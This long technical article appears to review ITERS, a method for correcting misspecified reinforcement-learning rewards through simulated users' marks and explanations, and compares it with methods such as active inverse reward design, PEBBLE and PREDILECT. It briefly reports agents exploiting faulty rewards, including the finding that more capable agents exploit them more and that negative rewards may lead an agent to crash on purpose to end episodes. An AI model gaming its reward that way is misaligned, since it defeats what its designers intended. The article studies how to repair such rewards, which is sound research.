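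Stopping at the limit is sometimes right. A shop owner who accepts five deliveries a week has no complaint about an agent that orders five times. In the grid, however, the limit is only a stand-in for the real complaint, which is that the agent doesn't go anywhere. An agent that turns three times, steps forward and repeats this never makes four turns in a row. It moves in a small square and loses 1 on every fourth step, for a return of −5 in an episode of 20 steps. This is worse than walking to a goal three cells away, which returns −2, but better than walking eight steps from one corner to a goal in the opposite one, which returns −7. Marking more four-turn stretches can't change that. With γ = 0.9, the small square returns −1.86, which is better than even the −1.9 for walking to the nearer goal.

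The rule of four turns is still a sensible choice because a fourth turn in a row is always wasted. The agent can only turn clockwise, so it needs three turns to go left, and a penalty on three turns in a row would also penalize left turns.

These figures assume that R_s predicts exactly 0 for three turns and a step. A real network would probably give some of the penalty to stretches that resemble the marked ones, which may help by increasing the penalty for moving in a small square. A person who saw that movement in the next summary could also mark it and give a new reason. The simulated user that replaced the person in the grid experiment could not, because it marked only runs of four turns.

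## What the ITERS experiments tested and found

Every mark in the ITERS experiments came from a simulated user, a program that objected to one pattern of behaviour and always gave the same reason for it. In each task, Gajcin and colleagues left a single term out of the reward, and the simulated user complained about what that term would have discouraged:

| Task | Missing from the written reward | What the simulated user marks | Reason it gives |
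|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Penalty for turning | Four turns in a row, at most once per round | The four turning actions |
| Highway | Penalty for changing lanes | Every five-step stretch with more than two lane changes | The car's y coordinate |
| Stock ordering | Cost of delivery | Every seven-day stretch with more than five orders | COUNT(ACTION > 0) > 5 |

They ran each setting three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. For comparison, they trained two more DQN agents without feedback, one on the true reward and one on the faulty reward. Three runs is a small number, because a setting that fails 30 percent of the time still has a 34 percent chance of succeeding in all three.

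### The highway and the shop

On the highway, the agent knows the position and speed of its own car and of the four nearest vehicles, and at each step it can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Its reward is a weighted sum of two terms, one for avoiding collisions and one for keeping to a safe speed.

The Farama Foundation's documentation for the simulator lists a reward for each lane change, set to 0 by default. A developer who dislikes lane changes could therefore repair the reward by editing one number. The test is clean because the experimenters know the right answer, but ITERS is meant for harder situations, in which nobody has worked out what the reward lacks. The agent acts once per second by default. If Gajcin and colleagues kept that setting, their simulated user objects only when the agent changes lanes three or more times in five seconds.

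In the stock-ordering task, each day for 14 days, the agent sees how many items the shop has and decides how many to buy. The shop then sells as many as customers want, on average 30 a day. The reward includes the income from sales, the price of the items bought and a penalty for having too little stock. Deliveries are free, so ordering 30 items every day costs the same as ordering 60 every other day. The agent can't see how often it has ordered that week, but it can still stay within the simulated user's limit by buying two days' supply whenever stock runs low, which means ordering three or four times a week.

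The limit is looser than a real delivery cost would be. A shop owner who pays for each delivery prefers three a week to five, but the simulated user accepts either.

### Results for different penalty strengths

In each task, the agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward for at least one value of λ, the weight of the penalty. In the highway task, Gajcin and colleagues measured performance by the number of lane changes.

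| Task | λ tried | Best λ | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 was slower; 0.01 and 0.05 fell short after 50 rounds |
| Stock ordering | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.2 were slower; 0.01 fell short after 30 rounds but beat the agent with the faulty reward |
| Highway | 0.5, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.5 and 1 did not reduce lane changes enough in 50 rounds |

The main positive result is that the marks overcame the fault even though the written reward favoured or at least allowed it throughout training.

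The grid results also suggest that the reward-shaping model, R_s, was imprecise even in the simplest task. If it penalised only spinning, a larger λ should never slow learning, yet learning was slower at 0.2 than at 0.1. The failure at 0.05 is also odd because, by the earlier arithmetic for the grid, about 18 marked rounds should be enough even with the goal in the opposite corner, if R_s predicts the counts exactly.

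Gajcin and colleagues tried 11 settings of λ in 33 runs to find a good one, and they could tell which was best by comparing the results with an agent trained on the true reward. A real user wouldn't have that agent, so they would have to repeat the whole procedure for several values of λ, marking trajectories each time, and then choose the best one by eye.

### Why the highway result is a count of lane changes

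For the highway task, Gajcin and colleagues plotted the average number of lane changes in five steps instead of the true reward. They explain that the simulator normalises rewards, so the agents' overall scores differed too little to show up in a graph.

The Farama Foundation's code normalises the reward by rescaling it so that a crash gives 0 and the best possible step gives 1. If a crash gives −1 and the best step gives 0.5 before rescaling, the range is 1.5, and a lane-change penalty of 0.1 shrinks to 0.07. Any passenger would notice a car changing lanes at every other step, but if it otherwise drives perfectly, it loses only about 3 percent of its reward.

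Lane changes are a sensible thing to plot, but they don't show whether the car still drives well. A car can avoid changing lanes by crawling along behind a lorry, or by running into it. The Farama Foundation rules out negative rewards because they may lead an agent to crash on purpose to end the episode early. ITERS reintroduces them. With λ at 2, it subtracts 2 from the reward at each step of a stretch that the person has marked in a single round, which is twice the maximum reward for a step. Gajcin and colleagues write that agents trained on the different rewards performed about equally well overall. If that includes the ITERS agents, frequent crashes are unlikely. Reporting crash rates and speeds alongside the lane changes would have shown whether the car still drove well.

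In an appendix, Gajcin and colleagues also summarised the policy of the agent with the faulty reward as a set of Boolean rules and checked how far each agent's actions agreed with those rules. The two policies differed, but this doesn't establish which agent drives better.

R_s probably gave most real lane changes a value well below 1, so the penalty was too small when λ was 0.5 or 1 but large enough when λ was 2. The reward for each step ranges from 0 to 1. If R_s had recognised the weaving and predicted a count of 1, a λ of 0.5 would have subtracted half the maximum reward for a step. Weaving between lanes surely gains the car far less than that, so even this penalty should have stopped it. Low predictions would also fit the problem with the artificial variants, which differ so much from real driving that a network can learn to tell the two apart.

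### The number of marks

Over three runs with the best λ for each task, the simulated user made an average of 3 marks per run in the grid task, 4.34 in the stock-ordering task and 123.33 in the highway task.

Gajcin and colleagues attribute the spread to how varied the unwanted behaviour can be. The grid agent can spin in only one way, so the first mark identifies the fault and later marks only strengthen the penalty. There are also few ways to order too often, since only 8 of the 128 possible weekly patterns of ordering and not ordering break the rule. On the highway, by contrast, the car can weave between many combinations of lanes, and its position is continuous.

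But the tasks also differed in the kind of explanation. The simulated shop owner gave a rule that covers all 8 weeks at once. The simulated passenger could only name a feature, the y coordinate, which can't express "more than two changes", so each highway mark covered only one path across the lanes. The experiments therefore can't show whether the highway task took 123 marks because driving is complex or because of the kind of explanation. Gajcin and colleagues could have tested this by running the highway task with a rule. If a handful of marks had then been enough, the kind of explanation would have been the cause.

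The figures are also hard to translate into human effort. A 14-day episode contains eight overlapping seven-day stretches, so ten episodes with daily orders contain 80 stretches that break the rule. A simulated user that marked all of them would reach 18 times the reported average on its first summary. Either the partly trained agents seldom ordered that often, in which case there was little to correct, or the total counts similar stretches only once. On the highway, the count may instead overstate the effort. A car that changes lanes at each of ten consecutive steps produces six overlapping five-step stretches, which a person would mark once as a single long swerve.

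### Missing comparisons

The explanations in ITERS are meant to reduce the number of marks a user has to make, but Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether they do. They did not run ITERS without explanations, or with explanations but without the 10,000 variants. Such runs would have needed no human users, since the users were simulated, and Guan and colleagues had already published an ablation of this kind for EXPAND. Without one, the 123 marks could be a tenth of what a user would need without explanations, or about the same number. The 3 marks in the grid don't settle this either, because there even a network that penalises every step equally can make walking better than spinning after two marks.

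The simulated users were also more reliable than people, because they never overlooked a fault in the summary, changed their minds or picked the wrong reason. Christiano and colleagues, who worked with people, assumed that one answer in ten was random. If one highway mark in ten were wrong, about 12 mistaken marks would put 120,000 misleading examples into the buffer, and the counts for those examples could never go down. The simulated users also never had two complaints at once, although a passenger might well dislike both the lane changes and the speed. Gajcin and colleagues name a user study as future work.

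### Active inverse reward design and the claim to be first

They also did not compare ITERS with any other method. They say this is because ITERS was the first approach to let human feedback contradict the environment's reward and to use that feedback to correct the reward. Yet they cite active inverse reward design as an earlier attempt to correct a misspecified reward.

That method builds on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer probably chose it because it led to good behaviour in the training environment, and it may be wrong in other environments. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate this with a shopping agent that books flights for Alice. She adjusts its reward until it picks the right flight from the training set, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because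 the agent never wrongly chose one. The next time it shops, it books an overnight flight.

Their software asks Alice to choose between candidate reward functions. It assumes that she chooses reward w with a probability proportional to

exp(β × true return of the policy that w produces),

where β measures how reliable she is. Suppose that one candidate leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight, and that the flights are otherwise alike. If Alice would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, the flights are worth −8 and −9 to her. With β at 0.5, the value in the experiments, she picks the first candidate 62 percent of the time. If she doesn't mind overnight flights, they are worth −8 and −6, and she picks it only 27 percent of the time. Software that began with even odds and saw her pick the daytime flight would now be 70 percent sure that she dislikes flying overnight.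 It chooses each question so that the answer will, on average, tell it as much as possible.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated answers on flight shopping and on a 10×10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After at most 20 questions per experiment, they measured how well the inferred reward worked in 100 new environments. Asking small, well-chosen questions worked better than ordinary inverse reward design, in some cases after as few as five answers. The candidate rewards were simple weighted sums of features, but the answers were enough to infer true rewards with hundreds of interactions between features.

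This feedback can clearly contradict a written reward, so Gajcin and colleagues' general claim to be first doesn't hold. But ITERS may well be the first method in which a person overrules the written reward by marking stretches of a deep agent's behaviour, and giving reasons, while the agent is still training.

Their objection to the older method, that the user must know every component of the reward and understand its effects, is partly right. Somebody does have to list the features in advance, and Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. But Alice had forgotten about overnight flights until the software's questions brought them up. She doesn't have to understand the weights either, because Mindermann and colleagues made sure she could answer every question by looking at the behaviour each candidate reward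 produces. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), likewise describes the user's task as choosing the reward that performs better in the training environment.

A comparison would have been practical in the grid, with the number of turns as one of the features. It would have taken much more computation on the highway, because the method requires knowing in advance how an agent behaves under each candidate reward. With the pool of 100 candidates that Mindermann and colleagues used, that could mean training 100 DQNs.

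The method of Christiano and colleagues was also an obvious alternative to test, and it needs no written reward that could conflict with the feedback. A simulated passenger who always prefers the clip with fewer lane changes would have been as easy to program as one who marks lane changes, although the comparisons would also have had to convey that crashes are bad. Testing this method against ITERS would have shown whether a faulty reward plus a few marks is a better starting point than no reward at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were among the later researchers who compared methods for repairing a reward with learning one from scratch, but they do not mention ITERS in their review of work on misspecified rewards.

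### Later tests

No replication or user study of ITERS seems to have followed. In the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) lists ITERS among other works that the thesis does not directly cover and describes it as the result of an internship at IBM.

The two user studies in the thesis concern explanations that software gives to people. In one, participants saw *counterfactuals*, similar situations in which the agent would have acted differently. These helped them understand the agent better than a rival method's counterfactuals did. In the other, participants saw *semifactuals*, different situations in which the agent would still have made the same decision. Participants rated these highly, but Gajcin found no significant effect on how well they understood the agent. A user study of ITERS would therefore have to measure more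 than satisfaction.

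## Which parts depend on the learning algorithm

Every ITERS experiment used a DQN, but Gajcin and colleagues call the method "completely model-agnostic" and write that any other reinforcement learning algorithm could replace the DQN. ITERS can run with other algorithms because it changes only the reward, which every reinforcement learning algorithm takes in. However, nobody seems to have tested whether it would work as well with them.

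Results from a related method suggest that a learned reward that is good enough for one learning algorithm may not be good enough for another. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained simulated walking robots on rewards learned from preference comparisons. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated user, the agents did as well as SAC agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with PPO, another common algorithm, did worse on the learned reward than on the true one, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Part of this difference came from a period of free exploration that only the SAC agents had, since adding it to PPO helped on two of the three robots.

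### Where feedback enters

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, distinguishes four places where a person's input can enter: the reward function, the value function, the policy and the decision, meaning the choice of a single action. Each suits different learners:

| Feedback changes | Example | Suitable learners | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | ITERS, FRESH | Any | A new agent can train on the same corrected reward | The penalty comes only after the action |
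| The Q-values | EXPAND | Q-learning methods | Feedback directly changes which action ranks highest | The written reward keeps pulling the values back |
| The policy | COACH | Policy-gradient methods | Suits feedback that depends on the agent's current behaviour | Old feedback may not fit the new policy |
| The decision | DQN-TAMER | Learners that score or rank actions | Advice can stop an action in advance | The effect ends when the advice does |

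Another advantage of the reward is that the learning algorithm traces a penalty back to the earlier actions that led to it. If a third lane change carries a penalty of 1 and usually follows directly after the second, then with γ = 0.9 the value of the second change also falls by about 0.9. However, as *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out, a reward can only penalize behavior after it happens. The car has to weave between lanes before it receives the penalty, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road.

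EXPAND applies feedback to the Q-values, and Guan and colleagues write that it works with any off-policy method based on Q-learning. An *off-policy* learner can learn from experience gathered with earlier versions of its policy, while an *on-policy* learner uses only experience from its current policy. EXPAND also needs a list of actions to compare, because its loss depends on the gap between the labelled action and the best alternative.

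COACH needs a learner that adjusts the probabilities of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, its deep version, replaces the advantage in the update formula with a label of −1, 0 or 1, so the label sets only the direction of the change. Guan and colleagues regard this formula as limited to on-policy learners, since a judgment relative to an old policy may be wrong for the current one. MacGlashan and colleagues expected COACH to combine easily with environment rewards but left this to future work.

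Advice applied when the agent chooses an action can leave both the reward and the learner's estimates unchanged. Bahrpeyma describes one such method, PIES, which reduces the advice's influence to zero over time. Under its stated conditions, the agent then converges to the best policy for the written reward even if the advice was misleading. But PIES, like DQN-TAMER, also discards good advice that contradicts a faulty written reward.

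ITERS and FRESH both add live human feedback to the environment's reward. Bahrpeyma's review of reward shaping includes no method of this kind. The review is not presented as exhaustive, but this omission suggests that few people have studied the combination.

### Penalties that depend on earlier steps

Q-learning assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the current state contains everything relevant to the next state and reward. ITERS can violate this assumption because its reward-shaping model R_s takes the last l steps as input, while the agent may see only the current one.

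Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and changing lanes gains it 0.1 compared with staying. R_s adds a penalty of 0.3 if this is the third lane change in five steps. The car's position, its speed and the surrounding traffic are the same in both cases below:

| Previous four steps | Gain from changing lanes | Penalty | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lane changes | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Stay |
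| No lane changes | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | Change |

A Q-network that sees only the current state has to give both cases the same value. Because it minimises squared error, it learns the average. If a share p of its examples follow two lane changes, and later rewards don't matter, that average is

0.1 − 0.3p.

With p = 1/2, the result is −0.05, so the car stays behind the lorry even when it has not yet changed lanes. With p = 1/5, the result is +0.04, so the car changes lanes even when it has already done so twice. The result changes sign at p = 1/3, and no value of p gives the right choice in both cases.

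The share p also depends on what the car does. Once it stops weaving, fewer of its new examples follow two lane changes, so the average rises and lane changes look attractive again. The car could therefore alternate between weaving and hardly changing lanes.

The ITERS experiments could succeed despite this because each task has a policy that satisfies the simulated user without memory. The car can stay in its lane, the grid agent can walk to the goal, and the shop can order two days' supply whenever its stock runs low. A passenger who wants the car to overtake when necessary but not to weave would be a harder test.

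The simplest remedy is to include recent steps in the state. Guan and colleagues stack four images for this reason, as the original DQN did, but Gajcin and colleagues don't mention stacking. A highway state consists of 25 numbers, five for each of five vehicles. Adding the previous four states and actions would bring the input to 129 numbers, which is still small. Covering a minute at one action per second would take 1,559.

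A recurrent network avoids the growing input. It keeps a short list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates the list at each step, so it can carry forward whatever matters from the past. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, used one as a reward model. They assume that the person's total score for a trajectory is

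G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), with h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

The rule δ updates the hidden state h. The network learns R, δ and the starting value of h from the total scores alone. During training, it gives the agent a reward at each step and adds h to the agent's state. By contrast, R_s has a memory of l steps but gives the agent only the penalty.

One of Early and colleagues' five tasks shows why both outputs matter. The agent has to collect a key before a treasure is worth anything, but its state contains only its position. A reward model without memory had a mean squared error of 7.76 in predicting the total scores, compared with 0.39 for their preferred recurrent model. They then trained DQNs on four tasks and SAC on a version of Lunar Lander. Agents that received the correct reward but no information about the past did poorly. Agents that used the preferred recurrent model came closest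 to those with the correct reward and hidden information, and outperformed them in two tasks.

This is direct evidence that a correct reward isn't enough when it depends on history that the agent can't see. It is less clear that the remedy would work with people. A program supplied all the scores, and a person would have to put a number on each trajectory, which Gajcin and colleagues consider too hard for non-experts. Early and colleagues also knew in advance that two numbers were enough to represent the hidden state. In most cases, though, at least 30 percent of the labels had to be swapped before the preferred model became as inaccurate as the memoryless model with perfect labels.

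Some methods still compute rewards from a window of recent steps. *PrefO2O* (2026) feeds the most recent states and actions into a reward model at each step and trains an SAC agent on the resulting rewards. Any such method raises the same question of whether the agent observes what the reward depends on.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

When ITERS raises a penalty, the transitions from earlier rounds in the DQN's replay buffer still carry the old one. (The replay buffer is separate from the buffer B, which holds the examples for training R_s.)

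Take the grid task with λ = 0.1, and suppose that the person marks spinning after every round. Suppose also that the agent spins equally often in each round and that the replay buffer discards nothing. A buffer of a million transitions, the size in the original DQN, would hold an entire grid run. The penalties for completing four turns in a row are then:

| Training round | Current penalty | Average penalty in the buffer at the end of the round |
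|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The agent learns from about half the current penalty. In the earlier example, with a goal three cells away and episodes of 20 steps, walking earns more than spinning once the penalty exceeds about 0.12. The current penalty passes that in round 3, but the average penalty in the buffer doesn't until round 4. The person therefore has to mark the spinning a third time, although two marks were enough. Because counts never fall, the extra penalty is permanent.

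Lee and colleagues solve this problem by *relabelling*. Each time their reward model changes, they recompute the reward of every transition in the replay buffer. Relabelling significantly improved performance in a test with a four-legged robot, averaged over ten runs. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using on-policy learners, which don't reuse old experience but need more experience to learn. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026) uses relabelling with a DQN, each time it updates a reward model trained on a language model's preferences.

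Gajcin and colleagues don't mention the DQN's replay buffer or report relabelling the rewards stored in it. They write only that training resumes with the new reward. If they kept the old rewards, that may be one reason the smaller values of λ worked too slowly.

Relabelling takes slightly more work in ITERS than in PEBBLE, where the reward depends on a single step. R_s depends on the last l steps, so the buffer has to keep transitions in order or store each one with its recent history. The software could instead empty the buffer at the start of each round, which is one of the mitigations Bahrpeyma proposes, but the agent would then lose all its earlier experience, including the large part that nobody had objected to.

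### A reward that changes every round

Relabelling gives all stored transitions the same reward function, but the function still changes after the next round. Bahrpeyma's framework for dynamic reward shaping, meaning shaping whose rule changes during training, sets out what theory can guarantee in this case. The main result, by Devlin and Kudenko, extends the potential-based theorem to a potential that changes at every step k:

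F = γΦ_{k+1}(s') − Φ_k(s).

When the agent enters a state, it receives that state's new potential, discounted, and it loses exactly that potential when it leaves. The terms therefore still cancel, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying a fixed shaping term by a changing weight would prevent this cancellation, because the potential added on arrival would differ from the one subtracted on departure.

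This guarantee does not help ITERS, because ITERS has to change the best policy. The framework also has no theorem showing that a changing penalty will lead an agent to the behaviour the person wants.

Theoretical guarantees cover at most a single round. R_s stays fixed while the agent trains, so if the agent can see the last l steps and the software relabels the buffer, each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Tabular Q-learning would solve it given enough time and exploration, but a DQN has no such guarantee, and a round lasts only 10,000 or 20,000 steps. Bahrpeyma notes that on-policy learners have no old rewards to relabel, but their value estimates still have to adjust to each new reward.

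After the person stops marking trajectories, a developer could freeze R_s and train a new agent from scratch on the corrected reward. This would show whether the reward is right or whether the first agent's success depended on the sequence of reward changes during its training. Using SAC or PPO for the new agent would also test the claim that ITERS is model-agnostic.

The new agent might well fail such a test, because R_s was trained only on faults that a DQN produced and a person marked, and another learner may produce different ones. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents typically exploited a faulty reward more, so a correction that is sufficient for a weak learner may be too little for a strong one.

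### The size of the penalty

The right weight λ depends on the scale of the written reward and on how the learner processes rewards. The original DQN set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. If a step on the highway is worth 0.8 and the penalty is 0.5, the remaining 0.3 still becomes 1, so the penalty has no effect. In the grid, the same rule would change even a 0.01 penalty for turning to −1, so the smallest λ would work as well as the largest. Since the results in the grid did depend on λ, Gajcin and colleagues probably didn't process rewards this way. Anyone who does should apply the rule to the written reward first and subtract the penalty afterwards.

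SAC poses a different problem, because it gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions whose values differ by 0.1, and the weight of the bonus, the *temperature*, is 0.2. The better action is then exp(0.1/0.2), or about 1.65, times as likely as the other, so the agent picks it only 62 percent of the time. A DQN always picks it, except when exploring. For SAC to pick it 90 percent of the time, the values would have to differ by 0.44. A λ that is just large enough for a DQN could therefore leave an SAC agent taking the unwanted action more than a third of the time.

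Some software also rescales rewards during training. Bahrpeyma warns that this can change the balance between the written reward and the added term, and suggests monitoring the two separately. Someone who changes the learner will probably have to search for λ again, and each value they try may need a new set of marks.

### Images and continuous actions

ITERS also depends on the environment, because its explanations refer to named features, which raw images lack. Xiao and colleagues could train FRESH on Atari screens because their labels did not include explanations. Guan and colleagues needed object-detection software to collect explanations about images.

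Feedback through the reward has an advantage here because R_s and the agent can use different inputs. In a simulator, the agent could learn from the screen while R_s uses the positions and speeds of the cars directly. A passenger could then select speed as a reason even though the agent's input has no such feature. Outside a simulator, R_s would need sensors or a detector for those features, and its penalties would be only as accurate as the readings.

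The lack of tests with continuous actions is a more serious gap in the evidence. Gajcin and colleagues justify feedback on whole trajectories by pointing to environments with continuous actions, where one action may hardly differ from another. However, the grid agent has two actions, the car has five, and the shop chooses from a discrete set of order sizes. A standard DQN can't handle continuous actions, such as steering angles, because it computes a separate value for each action and there would be infinitely many. SAC can handle them because it trains a separate network to choose actions.

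Replacing the DQN with SAC would let the car choose any steering angle, but explanations that cite the action would then generalize poorly. Suppose a passenger objects to jerky steering and marks five steps, giving the action as the reason. The software keeps those steering angles in all 10,000 variants, apart from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. If angles range from −1 to 1, nearly all the variants lie within 0.002 of the original at each step, a band covering 0.2 percent of the range. Over five steps, they cover about 3 in 100 trillion of the possible steering sequences. The next jerk will use different angles, so it won't match the first and its count will start again at 1.

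A rule that counts large changes in angle would cover all of these cases with one mark, but the passenger would have to set the threshold.

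## Explanations in free text, 2024 to 2026

A passenger can complain about jerky steering in one sentence, without setting a threshold or knowing which features the software records. Researchers tried to train agents with everyday language before large language models were available. Krening and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, had people explain how to play a Mario game, then used sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive and negative, to separate advice from warnings. In LEARN, from *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019), a network scored how well the agent's past actions matched a written instruction, and the agent earned extra reward for a good match. However, an instruction describes what the agent should do and doesn't explain what was wrong with its past actions.

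### PREDILECT

Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, added typed reasons to preference comparisons. A person watches two segments, picks the better one and can type why. The software then processes the reason in four steps:

1. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, receives the reason and a list of features that the developers consider relevant. For each feature the person mentioned, it returns a sentiment (positive or negative) and a magnitude (high or low).
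2. The software computes the listed features at every step of the preferred segment, such as the robot's distance in metres from the nearest person.
3. A search finds the stretch of L steps in which the feature is highest, or lowest if the magnitude is "low". Holk and colleagues call this stretch a *highlight*.
4. The highlight joins the training data for the reward model, labelled positive or negative according to the sentiment.

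In the main experiment, a robot has to reach a star in a corridor where people are walking. The listed features are the robot's distance to the goal, its distance to people and its speed. For example, when given the reason that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace", GPT-4 returned "distance to human: positive, high" and "speed: positive, low".

To see what the search does with this, take a preferred segment of eight steps, with invented values, and let L be 3:

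| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest person (m) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The average distance is greatest in steps 5 to 7 and the average speed is lowest in steps 3 to 5, so these two ranges become positive highlights. The wall is left out because the list contains no feature for it. The speed highlight also includes step 3, where the robot comes closest to a person, so training will raise the predicted reward for a step that the participant might well have disliked.

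The reward model still learns from the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and two extra terms bring in the highlights. Let S(h) be the sum of the predicted rewards r̂ over a highlight h, in which a factor κ below 1 makes earlier steps count for less:

S(h) = r̂(last step) + κ r̂(step before) + κ² r̂(step before that) + …

If the model predicts 0.1 for each of steps 5 to 7 and κ is 0.9, S is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271. Holk and colleagues want training to raise S for positive highlights and lower it for negative ones. With positive weights α₊ and α₋, the loss that does this is

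comparison loss − α₊ S(positive highlights) + α₋ S(negative highlights).

They print the two extra terms with the opposite signs. Training minimises the loss, so the printed version would lower the reward for whatever people praised and raise it for whatever they criticised. The good results suggest the software used the intended signs.

Even with the right signs, the extra terms have no built-in limit. Adding the same amount to every predicted reward leaves the comparisons unchanged, since both segments gain equally, but it raises S for every positive highlight. A model trained mostly on praise can therefore reduce its loss by predicting higher rewards everywhere, unless something limits its output. If episodes end at the goal, such a reward gives the agent an incentive to delay, as summing mostly positive feedback did in Mountain Car.

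Highlights can also record a fault in the segment the person preferred, which a comparison can't. But the search covers only the preferred segment. A person might choose video B because the robot in video A came too close to someone. If GPT-4 then returns "distance to human: negative, low", the search finds the closest approach in B and lowers the reward there, even if the robot in B kept a comfortable distance throughout.

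### Results with simulated and human trainers

Holk and colleagues ran simulated tests in Reacher, where an arm must touch a target, and Cheetah, where a two-legged figure must run. A simulated user chose the segment with the higher true reward 90 percent of the time. Agents learned faster from 200 comparisons with highlights than from 400 without.

The simulated user wrote no text. Instead, it highlighted a feature when its value crossed a threshold. The features were forward speed in Cheetah and distance to the target in Reacher, which make up most of the true reward in those tasks, so the highlights came close to revealing the reward itself. Even so, highlights alone did badly. In Cheetah, they led to a final reward of 635 with 200 queries and 968 with 400, compared with 2,378 for 200 queries that combined highlights and comparisons.

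For the corridor task, Holk and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They imagined being the people in the corridor and judged the robot by how comfortable they would feel and by its success. Twenty people gave comparisons with optional reasons, and another 20 gave comparisons only. Each person judged 20 pairs, for 400 preferences per group. The software trained the reward model once on this feedback, and the robot then trained for 500,000 steps. Its reward settled just above 0.8 with the reasons and around 0.6 without them.

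This is better evidence than the simulations, because the reasons came from people who did not know the feature list. Participants with a preference typed a reason 61 percent of the time, so the difference between the groups probably came from a little over 200 reasons. But the groups were matched on the number of answers rather than the time spent, and typing takes time. The result is also a reward score, and it would be stronger evidence if the participants had also rated the trained robots.

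In another run, Holk and colleagues used only the reasons about safety. The robot can raise or lower a "social force" that pushes it away from people, and it kept this force higher throughout training than a robot trained on comparisons alone. Developers can filter people's reasons by topic, which they can't do with comparisons alone.

### Errors in reading the reasons

Holk and colleagues checked GPT-4's output against that of a human labeller:

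| | Feature | Sentiment | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| False positives | 11.5% | 13% | 8% |

The accuracy figures count features that GPT-4 missed as errors, but a missed feature does little harm because the person's preference is still used. False positives are more serious, and 11.5 percent of the features GPT-4 reported were ones the person had never mentioned. When GPT-4 and the labeller agreed on a feature, they disagreed about its sentiment in 13 percent of cases and about its magnitude in 8 percent.

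The sample was probably small. The accuracies of 85.71, 77.14 and 80 percent are what 30, 27 and 28 correct answers out of 35 would give. With 35 cases, the true accuracy for features could be anywhere from about 70 to 94 percent.

The combination of sentiment and magnitude also has to be right, because it determines whether the reward favours more or less of a feature. "Speed: positive, low" raises the reward for the slowest stretch, and "speed: negative, high" lowers it for the fastest, so both favour a slower robot. GPT-4 produced each of these labels for a different reason containing the words "moved at a slower pace". If only the sentiment or only the magnitude is wrong, the direction reverses. For example, "speed: positive, high" rewards the fastest stretch. Such reversals occurred for 5 to 21 percent of the features that GPT-4 and the labeller agreed on, depending on how often the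 two errors coincided.

The prompt contained a short description of the robot's task, and most of GPT-4's errors were inferences consistent with that description. Holk and colleagues regard such inferences as useful in some settings, and they put the error rate in the low single digits if these count as correct. For someone trying to correct a misspecified reward, however, these errors are among the worst, because they replace the person's objection with the developer's idea of the task, which may be what was wrong.

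These are GPT-4's error rates from early 2024, and current language models very probably misread fewer short sentences. But a better language model still can't supply a missing feature, because PREDILECT, like the structured explanations in ITERS, depends on a list of features that somebody wrote in advance. A complaint that the robot keeps changing direction has no effect unless the list includes changes of direction.

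Also unlike ITERS, PREDILECT has no written reward for the feedback to contradict, so the learned reward alone determines the best policy. Holk and colleagues used PPO, an on-policy policy-gradient method, so old rewards in a replay buffer were not a problem. A DQN could train on the same learned reward, but they didn't try one.

### Reasons without a list of features

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* does not use the list. Its method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into an *embedding*, a sequence of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A second network turns each trajectory into an embedding of the same length, and the task description has one too. To compute a trajectory's reward, the software multiplies the trajectory's embedding by the task's, number by number, and adds up the results.

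ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's embedding into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder, and lets only the first part explain the preference. For example, if embeddings had just two numbers, the reason "the cube is larger" might be (1, 0) and the task (1, 1). A robot that lifts a large red cube has the embedding (2, 2), and one that lifts a small blue cube has (1, 0). Their rewards, the dot products with the task, are 4 and 1. Two thirds of this difference comes from the second number, which is unrelated to size and may represent colour. ReCouPLe trains the preference on the size values alone, 2 against 1, and adds a penalty of (2 − 0)² = 4 for the difference in the other value, so the network learns to stop rewarding colour.

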